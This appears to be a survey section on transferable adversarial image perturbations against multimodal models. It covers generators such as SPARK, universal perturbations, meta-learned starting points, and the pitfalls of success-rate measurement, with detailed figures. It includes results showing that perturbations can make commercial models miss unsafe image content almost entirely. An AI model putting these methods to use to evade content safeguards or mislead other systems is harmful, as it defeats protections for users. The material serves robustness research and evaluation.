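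Tao and colleagues give two explanations for the falling success of long runs. In the main paper they say that sign steps fail to converge, and in the supplement they say that these steps overfit to the surrogate. If overfitting were the only problem, an optimiser that came closer to the surrogate's peak should transfer worse. Poor convergence should show on the surrogate, but plain sign steps already fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images, and momentum fooled it on 100%. These results make poor convergence a less likely cause but don't rule it out, because success rates near 100% can hide differences in loss.

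More plausibly, MDCS helps because it takes smaller steps on pixels whose gradient changes sign from step to step. Such gradients may well depend on details of the surrogate, and smaller steps give those details less influence on the perturbation. The benefit would then come from which pixels the attack changes rather than from how fast it converges.

The same experiments also tested AutoAttack, a combination of attacks designed to measure a model's robustness reliably with full access to it. AutoAttack fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.5% of images but transferred worse than plain sign steps to all six victims. On Inception-v3, for instance, its success rate was 13.9%, compared with 18.5% for sign steps. This may be partly because AutoAttack does not keep strengthening a perturbation after the surrogate has made an error.

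Fewer steps can also be enough. On Inception-v3, two plain sign steps (37.1%) did about as well as ten steps with momentum (36.3%). The rate dropped to 15.5% with twenty steps, but the number of steps may not be the only cause. If the step size was the budget divided by the number of steps, as the paper defines it, the twenty-step attack probably also made a smaller perturbation, as in the earlier comparison of one step with ten.

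Transfer still requires adequate optimisation, because an attack that barely raises the surrogate's score has nothing to transfer. Once the surrogate reliably misreads the image, however, getting closer to its optimum may not improve transfer.

### Why targeted attacks keep improving

Targeted attacks on multimodal models behave differently from the early attacks on classifiers. Shahgir and colleagues ran PRAF-Attack from random starting points on 1,000 image pairs against six open victim models. Average success was 61.6% after 300 steps and 66.8% after 600. With this many pairs and victims, the five-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Citing earlier papers, they also say that returns start to diminish around 300 steps and that PRAF-Attack still improves beyond 1,000.

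At least three differences could explain why more steps help here.

- A targeted attack has to build a particular pattern, while an untargeted one only has to leave the correct answer.
- The newer attacks keep the step at 1/255 however long they run, so additional steps do not weaken the perturbation.
- They use new random crops at each step and several surrogates, which limits overfitting.

No published test separates these explanations. A useful test would run a targeted attack for 50, 300 and 1,000 steps, with and without random crops. If longer runs reduced success on victim models only when the crops were missing, the earlier warning about overfitting would still apply, but mainly to attacks that repeat the same view.

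Slow averaging of noise probably explains only part of the need for long runs. By the earlier estimate for M-Attack, the average of $n$ single-crop gradients has a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+40/n}}$$

with the true average gradient. This is 0.53 after 16 steps, when the first pixels can reach the edge of the budget, 0.94 after 300 and 0.97 after 600. If PRAF-Attack's gradients are similarly noisy, there is little noise left to remove after 300 steps. The later gains would then come mainly from revising the pattern as the gradient itself changes.

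A long run may also use many of its steps to find a reasonable starting pattern. When PRAF-Attack started from a pattern made by a trained generator, it reached 63.4% in 50 steps, which is higher than its result after 300 steps from a random start.

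## Better starting points and reusable perturbations

That last result used SPARK, a generator by Shahgir and colleagues. An ordinary attack starts from random noise on every image, so 300 steps on one photograph of a dog don't help with the next. SPARK learns from many pairs of source and target images, then proposes a perturbation for a new pair almost at once. This is amortisation, which means doing a large computation once so that each later use needs little. The initial computation can also produce a single perturbation that works on many images, or one starting point for many later attacks.

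### The break-even point

Suppose training costs $C_{\text{train}}$, the usual attack costs $C_{\text{old}}$ per image and the new method costs $C_{\text{new}}$. Training has paid for itself after

$$N^*=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{old}}-C_{\text{new}}}$$

images. SPARK's training took about 13.1 million TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), as many as 230,000 runs of PRAFAttack with three surrogates. That sounds enormous, but at a sustained 100 TFLOPs per second, which is plausible for one data-centre graphics card, it is about a day and a half of work.

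Shahgir and colleagues found that, for PRAFAttack with five surrogates, 100 steps starting from SPARK's perturbation work about as well as 300 from a random one. They put the break-even point in this setting at about 22,000 images. Their figures imply quite different break-even points for other attacks.

| Usual attack (300 steps) | Replacement | Saving per image | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack, five surrogates | SPARK, then 100 steps | 595 TFLOPs | 22,000 images |
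| PRAFAttack, three surrogates | SPARK, then 50 steps | 47 TFLOPs | 278,000 images |
| MPCAttack, three surrogates | SPARK alone | 56 TFLOPs | 235,000 images |
| M-Attack-V2, three surrogates | SPARK alone | 1,366 TFLOPs | 9,600 images |

The comparison is fair only if the replacement succeeds at least as often as the attack it replaces. In the last two rows, this is true for the kinds of images used to train SPARK but not for other kinds.

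The formula also assumes that whoever uses the generator also trained it. Someone who obtains a trained generator saves compute from the first image, so a defender estimating the compute an attack needs should look mainly at the amount used per image.

### How SPARK builds a perturbation

SPARK is a small network with 9.8 million parameters, which runs four times in a row. On each pass it receives the source image $x_s$, the current perturbation, the number of the pass $k$, and a vector $z_t$ that joins the target's embeddings from three surrogates (two versions of CLIP, and DINOv2). It never receives the target image itself. Its output is a correction to a hidden state $h$, which has one number for every pixel value:

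$$h^{(k+1)}=h^{(k)}+G_\theta\big(x_s,\,z_t,\,\tanh(h^{(k)}),\,k\big),\qquad \delta^{(k+1)}=\varepsilon\tanh\big(h^{(k+1)}\big).$$

The tanh function maps any network output to a number between −1 and 1, so the perturbation cannot exceed the budget. With a budget of 16, a hidden value of 1 changes the pixel value by 12.2, a value of 2 by 15.4 and a value of 3 by 15.9. Clipping would also keep the perturbation within the budget, but small changes to a value past the limit would have no effect, so the network would receive no training signal from it. With tanh, the signal weakens near the limit but never quite vanishes.

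The first perturbation is random noise, converted into a hidden state with the inverse of tanh. The training loss then scores the result of every pass:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRAF}}\big(A_k(x_s+\delta^{(k)}),\,x_t\big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of passes, $A_k$ is a random crop, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRAF}}$ is PRAFAttack's loss, which compares whole-image embeddings and intermediate layers. The loss therefore rewards a network whose first pass already gives a usable perturbation.

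Training covered 50,400 image pairs from 800 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and went through each pair about 160 times. It needed gradients through the surrogates because the loss depends on the surrogates, but processing a new image needs no gradients. Encoding the target takes 0.090 TFLOPs and each generator pass takes 0.071, so the total with four passes is 0.37 TFLOPs, compared with 57.0 for PRAFAttack.

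### Warm starts on six open models

Shahgir and colleagues used SPARK as a warm start by replacing an attack's random starting noise with the generated perturbation, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. They tested this on six open victim models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, with 1,000 image pairs in each of three test sets. The first set contains new images from the 800 training classes, the second contains images from the 200 classes left out of training, and the third comes from ObjectNet, a separate collection of object photographs. The table gives average targeted success. Every attack except SPARK alone ran for 300 steps.

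| Attack | Training classes | New classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
| PRAFAttack, random start | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| PRAFAttack, SPARK start | 69.0% | 66.6% | 52.0% |
| MPCAttack, random start | 48.5% | 44.7% | 31.6% |
| MPCAttack, SPARK start | 59.9% | 57.8% | 40.9% |
| M-Attack-V2, random start | 50.5% | 49.7% | 30.7% |
| M-Attack-V2, SPARK start | 65.8% | 64.5% | 45.4% |

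On new classes, SPARK's success rate on its own fell by 12.6 points. PRAFAttack's fell by only 2.4 points with the warm start and 2.8 without it, so the ordinary steps evidently corrected most of the generator's errors.

On the training classes, SPARK alone already beats MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2, so part of what they gain by starting from its perturbation could come simply from that perturbation being better than any they would have found. This doesn't fully explain the gain on ObjectNet, where SPARK alone succeeds on 19.9% of images and MPCAttack alone on 31.6%, but MPCAttack reaches 40.9% when it starts from SPARK's perturbation. An unsuccessful perturbation can still be a useful start, because the success rate counts only answers above a threshold, and a perturbation that falls short of it may already have produced part of the target, which leaves the next attack less to do.

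The evidence that a warm start saves computation is stronger than the evidence that it leads to a better final result. Running PRAFAttack for 50 steps from SPARK's perturbation beat 300 steps from random noise (63.4% against 61.6%). After 600 steps, the warm start reached 70.2% and the random start 66.8%. The lead had fallen from 7.4 points at 300 steps to 3.4, because the random start was still improving while the warm start had nearly stopped. With all three test sets combined, the lead at 600 steps ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 points across the six victims, and on two of them it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shahgir and colleagues are right that the benefit outlasts the early steps, but the two curves may well meet in a longer run.

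The generator also helped when PRAFAttack used five surrogates, although SPARK had trained on only three. Average success on the training classes rose from 72.6% to 76.2%. This gain was about half the gain with three surrogates, but it required no new training.

### Lower loss, worse transfer

SPARK uses the same weights on every pass. Shahgir and colleagues compared this with separate weights for each pass and with a single pass through a wider network. The success rates are for the training classes.

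| Generator | Parameters | TFLOPs per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9.8 million | 0.16 | 42.2% |
| One pass, wider network | 35.5 million | 0.37 | 43.7% |
| Four passes, separate weights | 39.1 million | 0.37 | 50.8% |
| Four passes, shared weights | 9.8 million | 0.37 | 53.4% |

For the same computation, repeating the network helped far more than widening it. Of the networks in the last two rows, the one with separate weights had a lower loss in training and on the validation images, but surprisingly, it transferred worse on all three test sets.

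A low validation loss does not rule out overfitting to the surrogates here, because the validation set held back images but used the same three surrogate encoders as training. A generator that had learned those encoders' quirks would do well on both losses. Choosing between the two generators by validation loss would have picked the less successful one. Holding back a surrogate would be a better check here too. However, the difference in success is only 2.6 points, and the results do not show how much two training runs of the same design would differ.

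The choice of loss had a much larger effect than scoring only the final pass, which lowered success by 1.2 points. With a contrastive loss like MPCAttack's, success fell from 53.4% to 41.6%.

SPARK apparently did not learn a general rule for improving perturbations that could be applied indefinitely. Running the four-pass generator for 24 passes raised success by only about one point, whereas 50 gradient steps from the same starting point raised it by ten.

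### AnyAttack makes one perturbation per target

SPARK takes both images as input. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained an earlier generator that receives only the target, as a 512-number CLIP embedding, and outputs a perturbation meant to make any picture look like that target.

The training data needs no labels. Each image in a batch serves as a target, and the training procedure adds the perturbation generated for it to other images in the batch. The loss is lower when the altered image's embedding is close to its target's and far from those of the other targets. Pre-training ran for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, using three graphics cards. Shorter fine-tuning then adapted the generator to a particular dataset and could add two more surrogates.

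The extra surrogates raised the attack's success rate from 17.5% to 44.8% of images in a test where a model judged whether a sentence fitted an image. The best earlier method reached 24.8%. Training on hundreds of millions of images had therefore not made up for relying on one encoder, which is consistent with the lesson from SPARK's validation loss.

Published success rates for AnyAttack range from 0.4% to 42%. Zhang and colleagues report 38% on GPT-4o mini, counting an image as a success if the model called the target's description at least partially relevant. Li and colleagues measured 42% on GPT-4o in the M-Attack paper. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, measured 6% on the same model, and Shahgir and colleagues measured 0.4% on six open victim models. Shahgir and colleagues used a stricter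 threshold, but Li and Lu used the same threshold as each other, so it cannot explain the gap between their results. Until someone finds the cause, AnyAttack is a poor baseline for newer generators.

### What a shared perturbation gives up

For a fixed target, AnyAttack gives every source image the same perturbation, so the attacker can add this universal perturbation to a new image without further optimisation. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, note that universal perturbations take little compute to reuse, but that they cannot exploit the particular features of an image and overfit the surrogate more easily.

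In the earlier linear example a universal perturbation would lose nothing, because the gradient of a linear model is the same for every image. In a real network it differs from image to image. Suppose that on one model, image $i$ has the gradient

$$g_i=c+d_i,\qquad \|c\|=1,\quad \|d_i\|=2,$$

where $c$ is common to all images, $d_i$ belongs to image $i$ alone, and all these vectors are at right angles. This is the earlier example with images in place of surrogates, so the same formulas apply. A perturbation made from $N$ images raises the score of each of them by $\sqrt{1+4/N}$, and the score of a new image by $1/\sqrt{1+4/N}$.

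Making a universal perturbation from 20 images instead of 2 lowers its effect on the images used from 1.73 to 1.10 and raises its effect on a new image from 0.58 to 0.91. The effect on a new image never exceeds 1, less than half of the 2.24 that a perturbation tailored to one image achieves. A universal perturbation used against an unknown model has to generalise both to new images and to a new model.

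Targeted attacks add a difficulty for universal perturbations. To turn a cat on a lawn into a dog on a lawn, a tailored perturbation can alter only the animal, but a universal one has to supply both the dog and the lawn and override whatever the image shows. Parts of it will also be clipped in some images, since pixels in a bright sky, for example, are already near their maximum value.

Reuse also makes the perturbation easier to recover, because someone who has many pictures containing it can average them. If a pixel value varies between unrelated pictures with a standard deviation of 60, the average of 100 pictures has a standard deviation of only 6, while a perturbation of up to 16 is unchanged. This matters particularly to people who want to protect a large collection of their own images from scraping.

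### From twenty images to any image

Lu and colleagues measured how much less successful attacks on commercial models are when images share one perturbation. For each target, they optimised a perturbation on 20 source images, then tested it on those images and on 30 new ones. The budget was 16/255, and any similarity above 0.3 counted as a success. FOA-Attack, which makes a separate perturbation for each image, provides a rough comparison. To test it on new images, they applied a perturbation made for one image to another.

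| Attack | GPT-4o, images used | GPT-4o, new images | Gemini-2.0, images used | Gemini-2.0, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack (one image at a time) | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.4% | 3.1% |
| Simple universal version | 66.7% | 38.0% | 61.3% | 36.8% |
| TarVRoM-Attack (universal) | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% |

A perturbation tailored to one image is almost useless on another. Optimising it on 20 images at once makes it work much better on new ones. Lu and colleagues' TarVRoM-Attack recovers about two thirds of FOA-Attack's success on images not used in the optimisation. On Claude, it reached 15.9% for new images, compared with 8.7% for the simple version.

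Varying the number of source images produces the pattern that the formulas predict. The figures are for TarVRoM-Attack on GPT-4o.

| Source images | Success on those images | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% |

In the toy model the gains nearly stop by 20 images, but here the last doubling added 19 points. The image-specific part of the gradient is probably much larger in real networks than in the toy model, and using more than 20 images would probably help further.

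TarVRoM-Attack makes three changes to the simple version. It compares each source with several crops of the target, including one centred where the surrogate's attention is strongest, gives more weight to patches that already resemble part of the target, and begins from a learned starting point. On new images and GPT-4o, adding the crops raised success from 38.0% to 51.0%, adding the patch weights then raised it to 52.0%, and adding the learned starting point raised it to 61.7%. The one-point gain from the patch weights is too small to distinguish from chance.

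Lu and colleagues say the crops help because averaging over several views reduces the noise in each step. But their printed algorithm instead takes a separate step for every combination of source image and crop, so an attack with four crops takes twice as many steps per round as one with two. Success rose from 42.0% with two crops to 61.7% with four, and some of that increase may be due to the extra steps.

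### A meta-learned start

The starting point in TarVRoM-Attack is itself a perturbation, the same for every target. Learning something that makes later learning easier is known as meta-learning, and Lu and colleagues use a simple form of it called Reptile. From the current start $\delta_0$, the method runs a few attack steps towards each of $B$ different targets, which gives the perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_B$. It then moves the start part of the way towards their average:

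$$\delta_0\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_0+\eta\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\delta_b-\delta_0\Big)\Big).$$

If the results for one pixel value are 12, 8 and −2, their average is 6. With a start of 0 and $\eta=0.5$, the new start is 3. Over many rounds, a value builds up if most targets push it in the same direction and stays near zero if they push it in different directions.

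This starting point contains less information than SPARK's, which depends on the particular source and target. It isn't tailored to any one target, so it presumably contains what helps with nearly all targets, such as a pattern that weakens the source's content.

Even so, it saves a lot of optimisation. The table shows attack success on GPT-4o for new images. One epoch is one pass over the sources and crops.

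| Epochs | Start at zero | Meta-learned start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.0% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 48.0% | 59.7% |
| 300 | 52.0% | 61.7% |

As with SPARK, 50 epochs from the learned start beat 300 from an uninformed one, and the advantage shrinks as the run gets longer. But the 50 epochs don't include the computation used to learn the start. In the printed algorithm, the first stage draws its targets from the same pool that the second stage attacks, so some of the apparent saving may be work already done on the same targets. Lu and colleagues say that the start also helps with targets absent from the first stage, which are the fairer test of amortisation.

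### When any wrong answer will do

An untargeted universal perturbation is easier to learn than a targeted one because it only has to push each embedding away from its original position. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, by Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), learns such a perturbation from one CLIP encoder. Their method, ETU, adds the whole perturbation to some images and a random piece of it, enlarged to full size, to others, so that each region has to be effective by itself. ETU also blends images to vary the training data.

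The perturbation had a budget of 12/255 and came from photographs in the Flickr30K dataset. The table shows how often a model stopped ranking a correct caption first. ALBEF is an image-text model whose design and training objective differ from CLIP's.

| Model | Flickr30K (images used) | MSCOCO (new images) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (surrogate) | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 56.8% | 78.6% |
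| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.6% | 45.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20.9% | 43.5% |
| ALBEF | 13.1% | 32.4% |

Success was higher on new images than on the ones used to make the perturbation, probably because MSCOCO has more competing captions, which makes it easier to push a correct one out of first place. The attack was much weaker on new models, but not on new images. The targeted attacks of Lu and colleagues, however, were less successful on new images, and even the best method lost 24 points on GPT-4o.

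In ETU, using the blended images without the enlarged pieces raised success on MSCOCO from 66.7% to 72.2% on CLIP's ResNet-50 but lowered it from 25.9% to 24.7% on ALBEF. More varied images reduce a perturbation's dependence on particular pictures but not on CLIP. Using both techniques raised success on ALBEF to 32.4%. The attack had a modest effect on captioning, lowering a standard score for BLIP's captions by 13%, from 131.4 to 114.8. X-Transfer, the universal attack with a large pool of CLIP encoders, addresses the dependence on one surrogate more directly.

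A generator can also produce universal perturbations. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) trains such a generator by reversing the contrastive training of image-text models, so that matching images and texts move apart. Zhang and Huang object that a generator trained this way may overfit to the kind of data used in training. SPARK's drop on ObjectNet shows that generators do face this risk, though SPARK is targeted and makes a new perturbation for every pair.

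*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where an attacker almost has to reuse perturbations. Some multimodal models read several images at once, such as all the pictures on a web page, and the attacker may control only one or two of them without knowing what the others show. LAMP learns a small, fixed set of perturbations, normally two, on the open model Mantis-CLIP. Unlike most attacks in this literature, it uses gradients through the language model as well as the image encoder. One part of its loss makes the tokens of unaltered images and text attend more to those of the altered images, so the attack also affects how the model processes images the attacker did not change. Another part weakens the link between an image and its number in the prompt ("image 2"), so the order of the images matters less.

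LAMP's success rate averaged 75.8% across seven models and five sets of questions, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier method. Two perturbations worked noticeably better than one, but using more than two added little. The absolute rates look suspicious, because a transfer attack normally does best on its surrogate, the model used to learn the perturbations. LAMP's surrogate, Mantis-CLIP, had the joint lowest rate of the seven, at 71.9%, while Qwen-VL-Chat had the highest, at 79.9%. If the rate counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given to unaltered images, weaker models would appear easier to attack. This would affect the comparison with earlier methods less, because their rates would include the same errors.

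## How success is measured, and which figures can be compared

Tests that ask for a caption are less likely than LAMP's questions to count errors the victim model would have made without the attack, but they require a judgment about whether the caption is close enough to the target. Researchers judge this differently, so two attacks with a reported success rate of 60% may not be equally effective.

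### The caption test

The usual test of a targeted attack is the one used for M-Attack. The victim model describes the altered image and the target image, and a language model acting as judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score is above a threshold.

For $N$ pairs with scores $s_i$ and a threshold $\tau$, the attack success rate is

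$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i>\tau\},$$

where each term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

The same model writes both descriptions, so its style affects both. But if the victim misdescribes the target photograph, it has to make the same mistake when describing the altered image for the attack to score well.

Nie and colleagues and Shahgir and colleagues gave their judges almost identical instructions. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean "same subject but different perspectives or missing details", and extra information should lower the score only slightly if it contradicts nothing. An attack can therefore pass at 0.5 even if the description includes much of the source image. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source was a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Several victim models described sheep inside a vehicle, and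 some mentioned the boat's Yamaha logo. In another example, Seed 2.0 called the altered image distorted and glitched but still described boats on calm water, as the attacker wanted. A person reading that answer would know something was wrong, but the scoring instructions don't penalize the attack for this.

Accidental matches add almost nothing to a targeted success rate, because the weakest attack that Nie and colleagues tested, Chain of Attack, averaged only 0.6% on ten commercial models.

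### What the threshold does

Suppose attack A scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 on four image pairs, and attack B scores 0.4 on all four.

| Rule for success | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 75% | 100% |
| At least 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Above 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| Mean score, whatever the rule | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Attack A's success rate ranges from 25% to 75% depending on which of the three rules is used, even though its scores stay the same. Attack B looks better than Attack A under the first rule and useless under the other two.

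The second and third rules differ only at a score of exactly 0.5, which Shahgir and colleagues count as a success and Nie and colleagues don't. This could matter because a language model asked for a single number may well give round values more often.

A threshold can also exaggerate small differences. On Kimi K2.5, Nie and colleagues measured success rates of 76.2% for MPCAttack and 67.8% for M-Attack-V2, but the mean scores were nearly equal, at 0.632 and 0.628. The 8.4-point gap comes from how the two attacks' scores are distributed around the 0.5 threshold.

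The mean has its own weakness, since a mean of 0.5 could come from all half-matches or from equal numbers of perfect matches and failures. A curve of success rates at every threshold gives the most information. Nie and colleagues plotted such curves for 19 victim models, and O-Attack stayed above FOA-Attack at most thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so its lead doesn't depend on choosing a threshold of 0.5. Many of the curves for both attacks approached zero at the strictest thresholds.

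### Keywords, labels and questions

Li and colleagues also tested M-Attack by keyword matching, in which GPT-4o checked which keywords matched the victim's description of the altered image. This test doesn't use the victim's description of the target. When GPT-4o was also the victim, 82% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, and 95% passed the similarity test at a threshold of 0.3.

Even the one-keyword rule looks stricter than the similarity test here, but it can also be looser. When Li and colleagues matched whole images on a single CLIP encoder, 7% to 9% of GPT-4o's descriptions contained a keyword, while 2% passed the similarity test. A common word such as "kid" can easily match by accident.

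Classification can be scored without a judge, because every image has a correct label. Nie and colleagues asked models whether images contained a given kind of unsafe content. O-Attack cut the share of unsafe images detected by GPT-5.5 from 76.3% to 9.1%, and by Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.7% to 1.0%. The figures for unaltered images are needed because GPT-5.5 missed 23.7% of the unsafe images without any attack, so counting every miss as a success would credit the attack with errors it didn't cause.

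Question answering has the same problem. In Nie and colleagues' test, Claude 4.6 and Grok 4.1 each answered only 45.2% of questions about unaltered photographs correctly, and Qwen 3.5 answered 78.8% correctly. Researchers can correct for this by reporting accuracy before and after the attack, or by counting only questions that the victim model answered correctly before the attack.

Question answering can also change how attacks compare. The following figures are averages over six commercial models.

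| Attack | Success in the caption test | Accuracy left on questions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 60.7% |
| M-Attack | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| FOA-Attack | 46.2% | 29.5% |
| O-Attack | 81.4% | 16.1% |

O-Attack succeeds twice as often as M-Attack on captions but lowers accuracy only 1.4 times as much. FOA-Attack also beats M-Attack on captions, but not on accuracy. The most likely reason is that any wrong answer lowers accuracy, so an attack can do well on that measure by hiding the source without showing the target. The two tests also used different images, which may explain some of the difference.

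### What has to be equal

A fair comparison of two attacks keeps the budget, surrogates, steps, views, computation, images, victim version, prompt and judge the same. Shahgir and colleagues' results indicate roughly how much some of these matter. In every row, the attack is PRAFAttack from a random start, and success is averaged over the same six open models.

| What changed | From | To | Success |
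|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 16/255 | 22.5% → 61.6% |
| Surrogates | Three | Five | 61.6% → 72.6% |
| Steps | 300 | 600 | 61.6% → 66.8% |
| Images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | 61.6% → 43.0% |
| Judge (five surrogates) | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 Terra | 72.6% → 82.4% |

Several of these changes are as large as the gains that papers report for new methods. Their size can also depend on the victim model. With five surrogate models, moving from ImageNet to ObjectNet reduced the success rate by about half on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 31.9% to 16.4%, but by only about a third on Claude Opus 5.5, from 69.1% to 45.9%.

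Changing the surrogates can also change the amount of computation. The five surrogates need 893 trillion operations per image and the three need 57 trillion, so the attacks compared in the second row differ greatly in computation. Attacks with the same perturbation budget can also differ in how visible their changes are, because the budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value. Under a budget of 16/255, Nie and colleagues' measurements imply that M-Attack changed the average pixel value by 8.7 levels out of 255, O-Attack by 9.4 and MPCAttack by 10.6.

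Attack settings should also stay the same across victim models. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues used a different step size for Claude-3.5 than for the other victims. If they chose it by looking at Claude's answers, the result relies on feedback that a pure transfer attacker would not have.

Using the same images for both attacks also lets researchers compare them pair by pair, so a difficult target counts against both. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. Shahgir and colleagues applied it to 3,000 pairs for each victim. On Gemma 4, the warm start raised PRAFAttack's success rate from 59.9% to 66.6%, a gain of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.5). The interval implies that about 16% of the pairs succeeded only with the warm start and about 10% only without it. Treating the two results as separate samples would have widened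 the interval by about a third.

### One method in several papers

M-Attack's title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4. Other tests of M-Attack suggest that much of the drop has a cause other than OpenAI's models becoming harder to fool. Every test in the table used three CLIP surrogates and a budget of 16/255.

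| Tested by | Victim | Images | Threshold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.3 | 86.8% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 60.3% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.6 | 39.9% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 29.1% |

The first four rows all have the same victim, but the success rate falls from 95% to 39.9%. Jia and colleagues' result falls between Li and colleagues' results at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, so the threshold may explain most of the difference between those two papers. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate is about 31 points lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 may well be harder to fool, but the choice of images and judge could account for some of this gap.

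Jia and colleagues measured 6.0% for M-Attack on Claude-3.5, and Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% on Claude 4.6. The same reasoning would lead to the odd conclusion that Claude became about seven times as easy to fool while GPT became harder. To measure a trend, researchers would have to give the same altered images to successive versions of a model and use one judge for all the answers. If they also stored the raw answers, a new judge could score old and new answers together even after a company has withdrawn the older model.

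The same problem arises when MPCAttack, which Li and colleagues built around differently trained encoders, is tested on different victim models. Its success rate averages 64.6% on the ten commercial models Nie and colleagues tested, but 48.5% on the six open models Shahgir and colleagues tested. In Nie and colleagues' tests, MPCAttack averaged a higher 71.5% on the 14 other models, most of them open, so the gap between the two papers does not show that commercial models are easier to fool. Shahgir and colleagues likewise found that PRAFAttack with five surrogates succeeded more often on open models (72.6%) than on three commercial ones (48.8%).

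Two open models appear in both papers at the same size, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Victim | MPCAttack, Nie | MPCAttack, Shahgir | M-Attack-V2, Nie | M-Attack-V2, Shahgir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 80.0% | 55.5% | 86.1% | 56.9% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 85.1% | 51.5% | 84.1% | 55.2% |

The two teams' results differ by 24 to 34 points on nominally the same victim. Both teams used a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, but Nie and colleagues gave MPCAttack its usual five surrogates (one of their tables lists six) and M-Attack-V2 four, while Shahgir and colleagues gave both attacks the same three. The images came from different collections, and the judges may have differed too. Changing either the surrogates or the judge can move a result by about ten points, so gaps of this size could arise even if the victims were identical. The two teams also rank the attacks differently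 on InternVL3.5.

### When researchers run the methods alike

Two large benchmarks have compared attacks on image classifiers under common conditions. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues implemented 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks in shared code, then ran 14,950 evaluations on two image datasets. Their code divides every transfer attack into the same stages (transforming the image, computing the gradient, choosing a direction and taking the step), so two attacks differ only in the stages their inventors changed.

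In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best untargeted transfer attack was SIA, which applies different random transformations to different blocks of the image. The best targeted one was Bayesian Attack, which treats the surrogate's parameters as uncertain. They also found that methods that aim for semantically meaningful perturbations generally need a larger budget to keep performing well, so a ranking at 16/255 may not hold at 8/255.

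The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers more than a hundred transfer attacks. They used the same 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255 throughout, normally with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and compared the attacks within each category. Some methods failed to beat older baselines, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that earlier comparisons were unfair. The table shows some of the untargeted attacks that change how the gradient is used. The review's averages cover 13 models, including the surrogate, so the last column gives averages recalculated without it.

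| Attack | Average in the review | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| Ten sign steps | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| VA-I-FGSM | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| AI-FGTM | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 65.4% |

VA-I-FGSM and AI-FGTM are newer than momentum but did worse, while GRA, another later method, almost doubled momentum's success on the unseen models. Including the surrogate in the average makes overfitting look less harmful than it is. Ten sign steps score only 2.6 points lower than one when the surrogate is included, but 7 points lower on the unseen models alone.

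All the methods in this comparison run for the same number of steps, but variance tuning computes extra gradients at each step, which may again explain part of its lead.

The review also counts every misclassification as a success. On a classifier with adversarial training, 17 of the gradient-based attacks scored between 39.7% and 49.7%. An attack of ten plain sign steps scored 39.7% there but only 7.5% on an undefended vision transformer. The classifier with adversarial training probably misclassifies many of the unaltered images, and these errors probably make up most of the 39.7%, since the defence is unlikely to have made it five times as easy to attack.

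These benchmarks use classifiers with fixed labels, so their rankings may not apply to multimodal models. The nearest multimodal equivalents are Nie and colleagues' tests on 24 models and Shahgir and colleagues' comparison using shared surrogates. Both groups tested their own method against competing or unmodified attacks.

### Checking the judge and repeating the tests

Shahgir and colleagues had two language models score the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.937, but correlation is unaffected by a constant shift, and GPT-6.1 Terra's scores were on average 0.116 higher than Qwen3.8-27B's. On ObjectNet, the higher scores raised PRAFAttack's success rate from 53.6% to 68.6%, although the images and the victim models' answers were the same.

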